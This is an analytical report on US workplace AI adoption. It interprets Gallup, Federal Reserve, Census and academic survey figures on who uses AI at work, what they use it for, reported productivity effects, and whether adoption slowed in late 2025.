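| Other jobs | 32% | 17% | 7% | 8% |
| Leaders | 69% | 44% | – | 17% |
| Managers | 55% | 30% | – | 15% |
| Individual contributors | 40% | 23% | – | 9% |
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 12% | 11% |

Daily AI use is more common in remote-capable jobs mostly because more people in those jobs use AI at all. About 29% of AI users in remote-capable jobs use it daily, compared with 22% in other jobs. If 29% of AI users in other jobs also used it daily, daily users would still be only 9% of all workers in those jobs, less than half the 19% in remote-capable jobs.

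The figures for all employees imply that about 40% have remote-capable jobs. If so, they make up almost two-thirds of daily users. The rest have jobs that can't be done remotely, like that of Gene Walinski, the Home Depot associate. But a third of people in remote-capable jobs use AI less than a few times a year or never.

A smaller poll found a similar divide. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 adults in the workforce for an advocacy group in June 2026 and found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers (Groundwork Collaborative, *AI at Work*, 2026).

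### Seniority

Leaders use AI more than managers, who use it more than individual contributors (employees who don't manage anyone). The gap in frequent use between leaders and individual contributors grew from 8 percentage points in 2023 to 21 in late 2025, but leaders were about 1.9 times as likely to be frequent users in both years. By the second quarter of 2026, frequent use had reached 51% among leaders, 36% among managers and 26% among individual contributors, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*.

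Kemp cautions that part of the gap likely reflects job type, since leaders more often hold office-based and remote-capable roles. Job type probably doesn't explain all of it, though. Suppose seniority made no difference among people with the same type of job. Then even if every leader had a remote-capable job, 66% would be total users, slightly below the actual 69%. Only about a quarter of individual contributors could have remote-capable jobs, because just 40% of them are total users. Such a sharp split in job type seems unlikely, so leaders probably do use AI more than other people with desk jobs. Daily work may differ even among desk jobs. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*, which covers Gallup's February 2026 wave, describes leadership and management as involving writing, planning, analysis and communication, all of which AI tools can readily help with.

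### Education, age and sex

The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* reports how many workers in a 2025 household survey had used generative AI for their job in the previous month, and how many agreed that their employer encourages them to use it.

| Workers | Used generative AI | Employer encourages AI |
|---|---|---|
| High school degree or less | 10% | 8% |
| Some college or technical degree | 17% | 12% |
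| Associate degree | 20% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree | 34% | 27% |
| Graduate degree | 43% | 31% |
| Age 18 to 29 | 20% | 16% |
| Age 30 to 44 | 31% | 24% |
| Age 45 to 59 | 28% | 20% |
| Age 60 and over | 13% | 11% |

Use differs most by education. Workers with a graduate degree are more than four times as likely to use generative AI as those who stopped at high school. Much of this gap may exist because more educated workers are more likely to have desk jobs.

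Workers under 30 use generative AI less than those aged 30 to 59, perhaps because more of them have entry-level jobs in shops and restaurants. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analyzed Gallup's data on more than 30,000 employees from 2023 to early 2026. However, among people with the same education, sex, race and working hours, the share who used AI frequently fell by about 0.2 percentage points with each year of age, so a 50-year-old would be about 4 points less likely to be a frequent user than an otherwise similar 30-year-old. A college degree made a larger difference, of 9 to 16 points, depending on what else the model included.

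Men and women differ more in daily AI use than in whether they use it at all in a given week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) looked at people who had ever used AI for any of 11 work tasks. Of these, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the previous week, while 29% of men and 32% of women hadn't used it that week. Makridis found a smaller gap in frequent use, of 2 to 3 percentage points. Men hold most jobs in computing, where AI use is highest, and neither comparison adjusts for occupation, so we can't tell from them whether men and women in the same job would differ.

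### Job quality

People who use AI also tend to have better jobs. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly have a "quality job", compared with 32% of those who never use it. The study surveyed more than 17,000 workers and rated their jobs on five dimensions: finances, workplace culture and safety, opportunities to grow, a say in decisions, and schedule and autonomy. Gallup ran the study with several partners, and its data are from early 2026, according to Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026).

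We can use these percentages, which describe the jobs of AI users, to calculate the rate of AI use in each type of job. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in the study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. About 41% of all workers had quality jobs. Together, the figures imply that roughly 36% of people in quality jobs use AI weekly, compared with 23% of people in other jobs. Even in quality jobs, about four in ten people have not used AI at work.

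*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) describes AI users as more likely to "already hold quality jobs". "Already" suggests that the good job came first, but the 52% and 32% figures come from one point in time and can't confirm that. Researchers could investigate the order by following the more than 11,000 people who took part in both 2025 and 2026. The simplest explanation is that well-paid jobs with regular schedules are often desk jobs. In Makridis's analysis, frequent AI use was also more common in higher-income households, at nearly 46% in those earning $180,000 or more and about 19% in those earning under $48,000 in early 2026.

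Control over how one works, which is one part of job quality, could plausibly affect AI use directly, because someone who can choose their own methods can try a chatbot without asking permission. The Federal Reserve found that 30% of employees who often or always control how they complete their tasks used generative AI, compared with 20% of those with less control. But employees with more education also have more control over their work, so this gap partly overlaps with the education gap.

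### Different habits in the same job

Workers' jobs don't fully explain how often they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis summarized in September, shows that people in the same occupation differ in how often they use it.

The researchers used answers from almost 14,000 workers in the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents typed in their job title, and the survey matched it to an official occupation. It then showed them that occupation's ten most important tasks, according to O*NET, a job database that the Labor Department sponsors. Respondents picked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI at work also picked the tasks it regularly helped with.

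The paper calls AI use "widespread but shallow". Most occupations have a substantial minority of users, but only 40% have a majority, and only 16% have more than 70% of workers using it. Rates are lower for individual tasks, with fewer than 3% of tasks above 50% and none above 70%. Even among software developers, about one in five don't use generative AI for their job.

Desk work doesn't guarantee high use either. Only 8% of receptionists and 17% of medical secretaries use generative AI at work, although a common measure of how well AI suits their tasks predicts 54% and 61%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, compliance rules and standardized procedures may limit use in these jobs. By contrast, 61% of construction equipment operators use it, against a predicted 20%. These gaps should be read with caution because the paper lists occupations with as few as 20 respondents.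 In a sample of 20, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about ±22 points, and the most extreme results in a long list are the most likely to be flukes.

Across all workers, occupation accounts for about 18% of the variation in who uses generative AI at work. This statistic tends to be low for yes-or-no outcomes even when groups differ a lot. In this case, 18% means that the rate of use in a typical occupation is about 20 points above or below the average. In Gallup's survey, the 34-point gap in total use between remote-capable and other jobs accounts for only about 11% of the variation by the same measure. Knowing a person's job therefore helps predict whether they use AI, but not with confidence.

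Occupations are broad categories, and two people with the same job title may do different work. The researchers therefore also compared people who do the same task:

| What the model includes | Share of variation in AI use explained |
|---|---|
| The task | 11% |
| The task, plus education, race, sex and age | 13% |
| The task, plus each worker's overall tendency to use AI | 44% |

Demographics add very little to predictions of AI use once the task is known. The education gap in the Federal Reserve's survey probably exists largely because education leads people into different work.

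The jump to 44% shows that some people use AI across many tasks and others for none. This is partly due to the survey's design, which counts anyone who reported no AI use at work as a non-user for every task. The rest may not reflect personality, because a worker's overall tendency to use AI includes the effect of their employer. Someone whose company blocks AI tools would look the same in the results as someone who dislikes them.

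### Access and encouragement

In organizations that make AI tools available, 67% of leaders, 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors were frequent users in Gallup's February 2026 survey. That 46% is twice the 23% among all individual contributors a few months earlier, and slightly above the 44% among all leaders, so access may matter about as much as rank. But employers have more reason to buy AI tools for staff whose work suits AI, so some of this difference would exist even if access had no effect.

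Among employees with access, frequent use also varies with how they see their workplace:

| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Frequent users among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

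"Everyone else" includes employees who agree, but not strongly, that their manager actively supports AI, so the 44% in the second row is not the rate among employees whose managers oppose it. Gallup reports that only 36% of employees in organizations that are integrating AI strongly agree that their manager actively supports it.

The first row probably covers fewer people than the role figures do, since even its lower percentage, 55%, is above the rates for managers, project managers and individual contributors in organizations with AI tools. Many non-users are probably missing from the responses because they would find it hard to judge how well the tools fit.

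Kemp writes that manager support and attention to existing workflows "play a critical role in driving employees' decisions to use AI". The percentages fit that claim, but they also fit other explanations. Managers may encourage people who already use AI, and frequent users have more occasions to notice such encouragement. The type of work could also lead to both encouragement and heavy use. A manager of programmers has good reason to promote AI, and programmers would use it a lot whatever their manager thought. The Federal Reserve's figures illustrate the problem, since employer encouragement and AI use both rise with education. Some people are also readier to "strongly agree" with positive statements about their workplace, and they may be keener on new tools too.

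Makridis, who works for Gallup, found that employees who said their organization had communicated a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, even after adjusting for demographics and other opinions of the workplace, such as trust in leadership. However, the main estimate doesn't adjust for occupation or industry. Reports of a clear strategy also depend partly on who is answering. College graduates were about 10 points more likely to report one, and so were people who received meaningful feedback at work. The feedback result suggests to Makridis that employees infer a "strategy" from how their manager communicates day to day.

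Elsewhere in the paper, Makridis follows the same people over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between them. But that analysis covers engagement, burnout and job satisfaction, and doesn't test what leads people to use AI. Makridis says the paper doesn't claim to prove causation as a randomized experiment would. An employer could run such an experiment by training a random half of its managers to support AI use and comparing the two groups' teams a few months later.

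Gallup sells workplace advice, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that better management would turn non-users into daily users. That is a reason to look for outside evidence before accepting the claim, but not to distrust the percentages.

### What holdouts say

Gallup also asked employees with access to AI why they use it rarely or not at all.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
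|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

People could give several reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The most common reason, preferring to work without AI, explains the least because it is almost the same as saying they don't use it.

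Privacy worries are almost as common among infrequent users as among non-users, so they don't seem to stop people from trying AI. The two groups differ much more on ethics and usefulness, by 18 and 17 points. Kemp's conclusion that these are the most significant barriers to starting is plausible, but it relies on people knowing their own motives. People may find it easy to object to AI on principle if they have no use for it, and those who object have little reason to look for uses.

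In the article on the late-2025 wave, Kemp called lack of usefulness the most common barrier to AI use. In February, it was the least common of these four reasons among non-users. The February figures cover only workplaces with AI tools, and employers may be less likely to provide tools where AI would be of little use. This and differences in the questions could each explain part of the change.

Other people have tried AI and found it unreliable. Bloch, a lawyer, tried it for legal research and told Fortune that it made up information, even in tools designed for lawyers. Bloch also worried that other lawyers would use AI badly and that judges would penalize them for citing cases that don't exist. In work like this, someone has to check every answer, which can cancel out the time saved.

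### Experience

Using AI may itself lead people to use it more. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers first have to learn what AI is good at and how to ask for it, and that each further use then costs less effort. The paper tests this in three ways:

- Among current users, those who had already used generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation.
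- Workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones where AI use is common. A 10-point rise in AI use on the other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the task in question.
- Workers whose job tasks made AI use likely were also more likely to use it outside work.

The first result is weak evidence of learning, because people who started early may just be more enthusiastic. The other two are stronger, since they are based on how often other people use AI for the same tasks. But they depend on the assumption that enthusiasts don't have more tasks suited to AI than colleagues in the same broad occupational group. The researchers could not test this reliably within narrower occupations, where people's tasks are too similar.

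If experience matters, some of today's non-users should become regular users, and Makridis finds that some do. Makridis sorts employees into frequent users, occasional users, and people who use AI once a year or less, then compares about 46,000 pairs of consecutive answers from the same people. Of those in the lowest group, 75% were still in it at their next answer, 16% had become occasional users, and 8% had become frequent users. Of the frequent users, 77% remained frequent users and 7% had dropped to the lowest group.

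Some of these moves may come from people interpreting the question differently at different times. The question doesn't define AI, but Makridis reports that Gallup first tells respondents that AI is when a computer "does or enhances a task" that a person normally performs, a definition broad enough to include a spell checker.

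## What do workers use AI for, and does it help them?

Workers who use AI mostly use it to write, look things up and get help with problems. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, about half of AI users used it for writing and editing, about half for search or research, and only 16% for coding. In organizations that had introduced AI, about two-thirds of employees said it made them more productive. But most executives who answered similar questions a few months earlier saw no effect on their firm's sales per employee. Both groups can be right, because small time savings among part of the staff may barely change how much a firm sells.

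### The uses reported with the 12% figure

The Associated Press story that reported the 12% figure also listed common uses of AI, but O'Brien and Sanders noted that those came from another Gallup survey. Gallup asked about uses in the second quarter of 2025, about six months earlier, when only 8% of employees used AI daily. Kemp's report on the August 2025 wave gives the results, and eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?* gives the exact figure for chatbots.

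| Question | Answer | Share of AI users, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What they used AI for | Consolidating information | 42% |
| | Generating ideas | 41% |
| | Learning new things | 36% |
| Which tools they used | Chatbots or virtual assistants | 61% |
| | Writing and editing tools | 36% |
| | Coding assistants | 14% |

These percentages cover only employees who used AI at least once a year, about 40% of the workforce at the time. The 42% of them who consolidated information were therefore roughly 17% of all employees, and the 14% who used coding assistants were about 6%. Few people used AI to make predictions or operate complex equipment. Kemp adds that the uses had not changed meaningfully since Gallup first asked about them a year earlier.

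Gene Walinski, the Home Depot associate who looks up electrical supplies, told O'Brien and Sanders he thinks his job would suffer without AI because he would have to tell more customers that he didn't know the answer. Andrea Tanzi, the investment banker they also interviewed, uses it to consolidate information, the most common use in Gallup's 2025 list.

Joyce Hatzidakis, the art teacher, began using chatbots to improve her messages to parents. She scribbles a note without worrying about the wording, tells the chatbot what tone she wants, and asks for another edit if the result isn't quite right. She says she now gets fewer complaints from parents. She has also used AI to help write recommendation letters, because there are only so many ways to say that a student is creative.

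Not everyone in the story found AI helpful. Michael Bingham, a Methodist pastor in Florida, asked a chatbot about the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury and got "gibberish". He would never use one to help write a sermon. The interviews illustrate Gallup's categories, but they cover only a few people chosen by reporters, so they can't show how common each experience is.

### Uses in May 2026

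By May 2026, 52% of employees used AI, including 15% who used it daily. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports what they used it for and how many of those using it for each purpose said it improved their productivity.

| Use | Share of AI users | Positive effect on productivity, among people with this use |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 51% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 65% |
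| General assistance or problem-solving | 39% | – |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 75% |
| Presentations or slides | 17% | 76% |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 77% |

The shares in the middle column add up to 206%, so users named at least two uses on average. The true average is higher, because Gallup also asked about other uses, such as managing email and scheduling.

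Frequent users were more likely than infrequent users to have every use that Gallup measured. In percentage points, some of the largest gaps were in general uses such as writing and problem-solving. In relative terms, the gaps were especially large for specialized uses:

| Use | Frequent users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistance | 22% | 8% |
| Automation | 21% | 8% |
| Task, scheduling or project management | 21% | 9% |

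Frequent users made up about 58% of all users in May 2026, but at the rates in the table, they would account for about four-fifths of the people who used AI for coding. Kemp concludes that frequent users also apply AI to tasks more closely tied to a specific part of their job. Using AI often may lead some people to find specialized uses, while programmers may use it often because it suits their main task.

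### Why the two lists don't show a trend

Gallup changed its categories between 2025 and 2026, so the lists' apparent shift in workers' uses from generating ideas to writing may not be real. In 2025, Gallup reported writing as a type of tool, separate from purposes such as consolidating information, while in 2026 it listed writing and editing as a use.

If an employee used a chatbot to turn three long reports into a one-page summary, "consolidating information" would have been the obvious survey answer in 2025. In 2026, the same employee could reasonably choose writing, research or information management. The most common answer could therefore change even if workers used AI in the same way.

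Coding is the closest match between the two years' categories. In 2025, 14% of AI users used coding assistants, and in 2026, 16% used AI for coding assistance. In both years, the share was 22% among frequent users and 8% among the rest. If the two categories mean the same thing, the overall share rose slightly because a larger proportion of AI users were frequent users, not because coding became more common within either group.

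### How workers rate the effect

Gallup found that in May 2026, 65% of employees in organizations that had implemented AI said it had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, including 17% who called the effect extremely positive. The February results were almost identical. Fewer than one in ten employees reported a negative effect that month, so more than a quarter reported neither a benefit nor a harm.

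Gallup's page of running results shortens this finding to "two in three employees", but the 65% covers only employees whose organizations have integrated AI. In May, 47% of employees said theirs had, and 65% of that group is about 31% of all employees. The share who see a benefit is probably higher, since employees elsewhere may also benefit from tools they found themselves, but this finding doesn't measure how much higher.

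According to Kemp's report on the February wave, the 65% covers all employees in these organizations, however often they use AI themselves, so it isn't the share of AI users who benefit. Some people who never use AI may have been thinking of their colleagues' work with it, or of AI inside other software. The share is probably higher among regular users, since Kemp found that frequent users were more likely to report strong gains.

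Ratings also vary by job. Among AI users in February, 21% of leaders said AI had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of individual contributors. Healthcare, technical and professional workers also stood out for the gains they reported. Service and office support workers were more likely to report little or no effect, or a negative one.

In May 2026, only 14% of employees in organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup takes the gap between 65% and 14% as a sign that, for most workers, AI improves productivity within existing ways of working rather than leading to new ones.

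That reading is plausible, but the two percentages exaggerate the contrast. The 65% includes both "somewhat" and "extremely" positive answers, while the 14% includes only employees who strongly agreed that AI had transformed work in their organization. A fairer comparison is between that 14% and the 17% who reported an extremely positive effect on their own productivity.

Employees who strongly agree that their manager actively supports AI are 8.7 times as likely as others to strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organization works. They make up 36% of employees in these organizations, so the figures imply that about 32% of them strongly agree that AI has transformed work, compared with about 4% of everyone else. Part of the gap may be due to people who readily "strongly agree" with anything positive.

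### More uses, higher ratings

People who use AI for more purposes are much more likely to say that it helps them. In May 2026, the share of AI users who reported a positive effect on their productivity rose steadily with the number of uses:

| Number of uses | Positive effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| One or two | 45% |
| Three or four | 66% |
| Five or six | 78% |
| Seven or more | 90% |

Kemp warns that this pattern does not prove that adding more uses would raise productivity. People who already find AI valuable may look for more uses for it, and some jobs and organizations offer more opportunities to use it. An employer who told staff to find five new uses for a chatbot might therefore get more use without much more benefit.

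The number of uses could also explain why people who use AI for coding or slides rate it more highly than people who use it for writing or search. Each person counts toward the rating of every use they report, which pulls all the ratings toward the views of people with many uses. This may raise the ratings for specialized uses the most, if people who use AI for coding usually use it for writing and research as well.

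In that case, the 77% rating among people who use AI for coding, compared with 65% among those who use it for search, does not necessarily mean that AI helps more with coding. Gallup could test this by comparing people who have the same number of uses but differ in whether coding is one of them. Kemp's advice that organizations should support a wider range of job-specific uses may be sound, but these ratings are not strong enough evidence for it.

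### Where the time goes

Frequent users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

The result fits the May list, in which writing and search were the two most common uses. It suggests that the benefit is mainly speed on particular tasks, although Jones reports that employees who use AI also describe gains in creativity. Spending less time writing may not save time overall, because checking an AI draft takes time too.

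*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults from the summer of 2026, which counted self-employed people and gig workers as workers. It found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. A third of all workers, or nearly three-quarters of these monthly users, said AI saved them at least one hour a week in total.

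The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Reported savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. Men were more likely than women to report saving time, and workers aged 25 to 44 more likely than younger or older workers.

These figures set a minimum for the average. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours and another 24% save at least one, the average across all workers, including those who don't use AI, is

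0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.96 hours a week

or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The true average of the reported savings must be higher, because many people save more than the minimum for their group. But these are workers' own estimates, and judging how long a task would have taken without AI is difficult.

### What executives report

In the report on the February wave, Kemp notes that chief executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia have reported minimal effects on productivity. This description matches *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in those countries. Its US survey took place in November 2025, the month Gallup finished collecting the answers behind the 12% figure.

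Across the four countries, 89% of the executives said AI had not affected the volume of sales per employee in their business over the past three years. In the United States, 91% said so. Most of the others reported an increase. The average gain was 0.29%, and the US average was between 0.24% and 0.29%.

The average is approximate, because executives chose from five options instead of giving a number. The researchers counted an increase of less than 5% as 2.5%, and a larger increase as 7.5%. They counted "no impact" as zero, but an executive might choose it for an effect too small to notice. If AI had raised sales per employee by 0.5% at every US firm that reported no impact, the US average would be about 0.7%.

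Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 US financial executives near the end of 2025 and measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and from those answers calculated an implied gain:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

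For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and reduced its employment by 0.2%, the implied gain would be 1.2%. The implied gain averaged 0.6% in 2025. Executives' direct estimates of the gain in output per worker averaged 1.8%, according to Fortune (2026), which covered an earlier version of the study.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay before the benefits show up in revenue, along with quality improvements that revenue does not yet capture. Staff may also get faster at some tasks while they spend time learning and testing the tools. As evidence of a delay, the researchers note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains they expected for 2026. This is weak support, because the same executives made the 2026 forecasts. John Graham, a co-author, told Fortune that the executives might simply be optimistic.

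Company data also show no clear gain from AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that from 2016 to 2025, large US companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. AI may still have helped them, because outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees may have been more interested in AI to begin with.

### How both can be true

If a firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and 30 of them save two hours a week by using AI, they save 60 of the firm's 4,000 weekly hours, or 1.5%. All 30 could truthfully tell Gallup that AI makes them more productive. If half of the saved time goes into work that leads to more sales, sales per employee might rise by about 0.75%. An executive could easily miss a change that small among everything else that affects sales over three years, and would then report no impact.

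Gallup also didn't ask how large the benefit is, so someone who saves ten minutes a week can say that AI has a somewhat positive effect. And some benefits don't increase sales. Hatzidakis gets fewer complaints from parents, but a public school has no sales. Other workers may use the time they save to do more careful work or to finish earlier.

Even when people use the time AI saves them for more work, another step may limit how much the firm gets done. If a banker finishes a document review in one hour instead of four but the deal still waits for the same weekly meeting, the bank won't close deals any faster. Kemp gives a similar explanation, that many organizations have not redesigned their work around AI. This is plausible, but neither Gallup's survey nor the executive surveys tested it.

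Workers may also overestimate how much AI helps. In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues asked roughly 3,000 US employees how AI had affected their employer's sales per worker over the past three years, a question executives had also answered. The employees reported a more positive effect than the executives did. Both groups rated the same thing, so part of the gap between workers and executives comes from who is answering. Executives probably know more about sales, while employees may know more about how the work gets done.

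Answers also depend on what the question measures. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, executives reported a gain in output per worker about three times as large as the gain implied by their own answers on revenue and employment. So the gap between Gallup's 65% and the executives' 89% partly reflects different questions, not just a disagreement between optimistic workers and skeptical bosses.

In Yotzov and colleagues' surveys, US executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by about 2.3% over the next three years, while employees expected 0.9%. The executives answered in November 2025, and daily use among employees has since risen from 12% to 16%, so a new survey could find larger effects.

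## Did workplace AI use level off at the end of 2025?

Workplace AI use kept growing after the end of 2025. Gallup described total use as flat in the fourth quarter, at 46%, but it rose to 50% the next quarter and 53% by August 2026. Frequent and daily use rose in every survey wave. Growth in total use has since slowed to one or two percentage points a quarter, so the evidence for a slowdown is stronger in mid-2026 than in late 2025.

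### What Gallup claimed

In the report on the fourth-quarter survey, Kemp described total use as flat "after sharp increases earlier in the trend" and wrote that overall adoption "appears to be slowing". The share of employees who say their employer has integrated AI tools also barely changed, rising from 37% to 38%. But frequent use rose three points, about as fast as earlier in 2025, and Kemp concluded that people who already used AI were using it slightly more often.

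Kemp suggested that differences between jobs might help explain the slowdown. Most people in desk jobs already used AI by then, so new users would increasingly have to come from jobs where AI has fewer obvious uses.

Others were already arguing that adoption had stalled. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from a Census Bureau survey of firms that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. Gallup's report seemed consistent with that, and one local news site summed it up as *AI use deepens, but adoption stalls* (2026).

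### The figures since 2023

| Wave | Daily users | Frequent users | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4% | about 10% | about 26–28% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 8% | 19% | 40% |
| Third quarter of 2025 (August) | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (November) | 12% | 26% | 46% |
| First quarter of 2026 (February) | 13% | 28% | 50% |
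| Second quarter of 2026 (May) | 15% | 30% | 52% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (August) | 16% | 32% | 53% |

The figures from 2025 onward come from Kemp's articles on each wave and, for August 2026, from Gallup's running results.

The total for 2024 is an estimate based on WCBM's figure of 26% for private-sector employees and Makridis's figure of 28% for the public sector. The true total may be a few points higher, because in late 2025 the figures for both sectors were three to five points below the figure for all employees.

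The 2024 wave is a useful precedent because frequent and daily use had not changed for a year. Gallup researcher Kate Den Houter reported in *AI in the Workplace: Answering 3 Big Questions* that one in ten employees used AI at least weekly and nearly seven in ten never used it, both "essentially unchanged" from 2023. Den Houter took this as a sign that more use would require leadership and training. Over the following year, daily use doubled and frequent use nearly doubled.

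Total use probably grew between 2023 and 2024. If the share of workers who never used AI stayed the same, the growth must have come from people who had used it once a year or less and began using it a few times a year.

### Was the flat quarter real?

Total use rose from 45% to 46%, a change within its margin of sampling error of about ±1.4 points. Gallup's data are therefore consistent with either a pause or nearly normal growth that quarter. Total use rose by an average of 2.6 points a quarter between the second quarter of 2025 and August 2026.

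The four-point rise in the next quarter was about three times its margin of error. If adoption paused in late 2025, it had resumed by February.

A steady rise would fit the figures about as well as a pause. A straight line fitted to the six waves since the second quarter of 2025 rises 2.6 points a quarter and comes within about 1.2 points of every result. Sampling error and rounding could explain gaps of that size. The November result is closest to the line, 0.4 points below it, and the August 2025 result is 1.2 points above it. The fourth quarter may therefore have looked flat mainly because the August figure was a little too high.

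Comparisons over longer periods are less sensitive to one unusual wave. Total use rose six points in the two quarters to November 2025 and another six in the two quarters after that. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the gains were:

- eight points for total users, from 45% to 53%
- nine points for frequent users, from 23% to 32%
- six points for daily users, from 10% to 16%

All three are several times larger than sampling error would explain. Comparing the same month in two years also removes any seasonal pattern, since teachers, for example, might describe their habits differently in August than in November. Gallup hasn't published quarterly results for long enough to show whether such a pattern exists.

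### Breadth and depth

AI use can grow in breadth, when more people use it, or in depth, when people who use it do so more often. Total use measures breadth. A simple measure of depth is

depth = daily users ÷ total users

The table shows this measure and the share of occasional users, who use AI a few times a month or a few times a year. That share is total users minus frequent users.

| Wave | Total users | Occasional users | Daily users as a share of total users |
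|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 21% | 10% | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 21% | 20% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 22% | 22% |
| November 2025 | 46% | 20% | 26% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 22% | 26% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 22% | 29% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 21% | 30% |

Daily use of AI doubled twice in this period, for different reasons. From 2023 to the second quarter of 2025, it rose from 4% to 8% because the number of users nearly doubled. The share of users who used it daily was about the same at the end as at the start, although it probably dipped to around 15% in 2024, when many users were new.

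From then until August 2026, daily use rose from 8% to 16% of workers, mostly because a larger share of AI users used it daily. If that share had stayed at 20%, the growth in total use to 53% would have raised daily use to only about 11%. Growth in total use therefore accounts for roughly three of the eight points, and the larger share of daily users for the other five.

The share of occasional users has hardly changed since the second quarter of 2025, while total use and frequent use have both risen by 13 points. The simplest explanation is that new users replace the occasional users who become frequent users. In late 2025, the share of occasional users fell from 22% to 20% while frequent use rose by three points, which fits Kemp's description of existing users turning to AI more often. By February the occasional share was back at 22%. Changes this small could also be due to rounding.

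Through late 2025, the deepening seems to have happened mainly in desk jobs. Kemp gives total and frequent use in 2023 and late 2025 for remote-capable jobs and for other jobs:

| Type of job | Total users, 2023 | Total users, late 2025 | Frequent users as a share of total users, 2023 | Frequent users as a share of total users, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable | 28% | 66% | 46% | 61% |
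| Other | 15% | 32% | 53% | 53% |

Total use more than doubled in both types of job, but users became more likely to use AI frequently only in remote-capable jobs, where the share of users who did so rose from 46% to 61%. In other jobs, frequent use grew only as fast as total use. The 2023 shares are rough because they come from small rounded percentages, but rounding can't explain a rise as large as the one in remote-capable jobs.

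A higher daily share doesn't prove that individual workers changed their habits. The same figures could result if new users started with daily use, or if some occasional users stopped using AI. Makridis's earlier analysis of Gallup's panel found that some people who hardly used AI became frequent users, while some frequent users nearly stopped.

Another survey also gives less support to the idea that people who use AI at work were using it more often. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports results from the academic Real-Time Population Survey for the year to November 2025. Overall use of generative AI at work and daily use both grew by just under a third, so the share of users who used it daily stayed about the same. In Gallup's data, by contrast, that share rose from 20% to 26% between the second quarter of 2025 and November alone.

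### Has technology reached its limit?

The best evidence that workplace AI use was leveling off in late 2025 came from the technology industry. Total use there rose from 76% to 77%, while frequent use rose from 50% to 57%. Kemp wrote that growth in total users showed signs of leveling in industries like this one.

*How Americans are using AI at work* (2026), an Associated Press story by O'Brien and Sanders that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, mentioned "indications that AI adoption could be starting to plateau". The remark followed a statement about technology workers. It makes sense if "adoption" means the share who use AI at all, but frequent use in technology had just grown by seven points.

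AI use in the technology industry may well be near a ceiling. Because 77% of workers there already use AI, total use can rise by at most 23 points, and some of the remaining workers probably have jobs where AI is little help. Others may object to it or face restrictions on using it.

One quarter is weak evidence for this, though, because a change in a single industry's total use can have a margin of error of five or six points. The one-point rise is therefore compatible with clear growth or a small decline. The evidence for the seven-point rise in frequent use is only slightly stronger. According to Gallup, frequent use in technology had also been 50% in the second quarter of 2025, so it did not change in the quarter before the increase.

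Workers can also use AI more often even if the total number of users stops growing. Daily use in technology rose from 31% in November 2025 to 44% in August 2026, and most of that increase may not have shown up in the total number of users.

Technology also employs too few people to hold back the national figure much. If it employed 5% of workers and its total use stopped growing after rising four points a quarter, growth across the workforce would slow by only 0.2 points a quarter.

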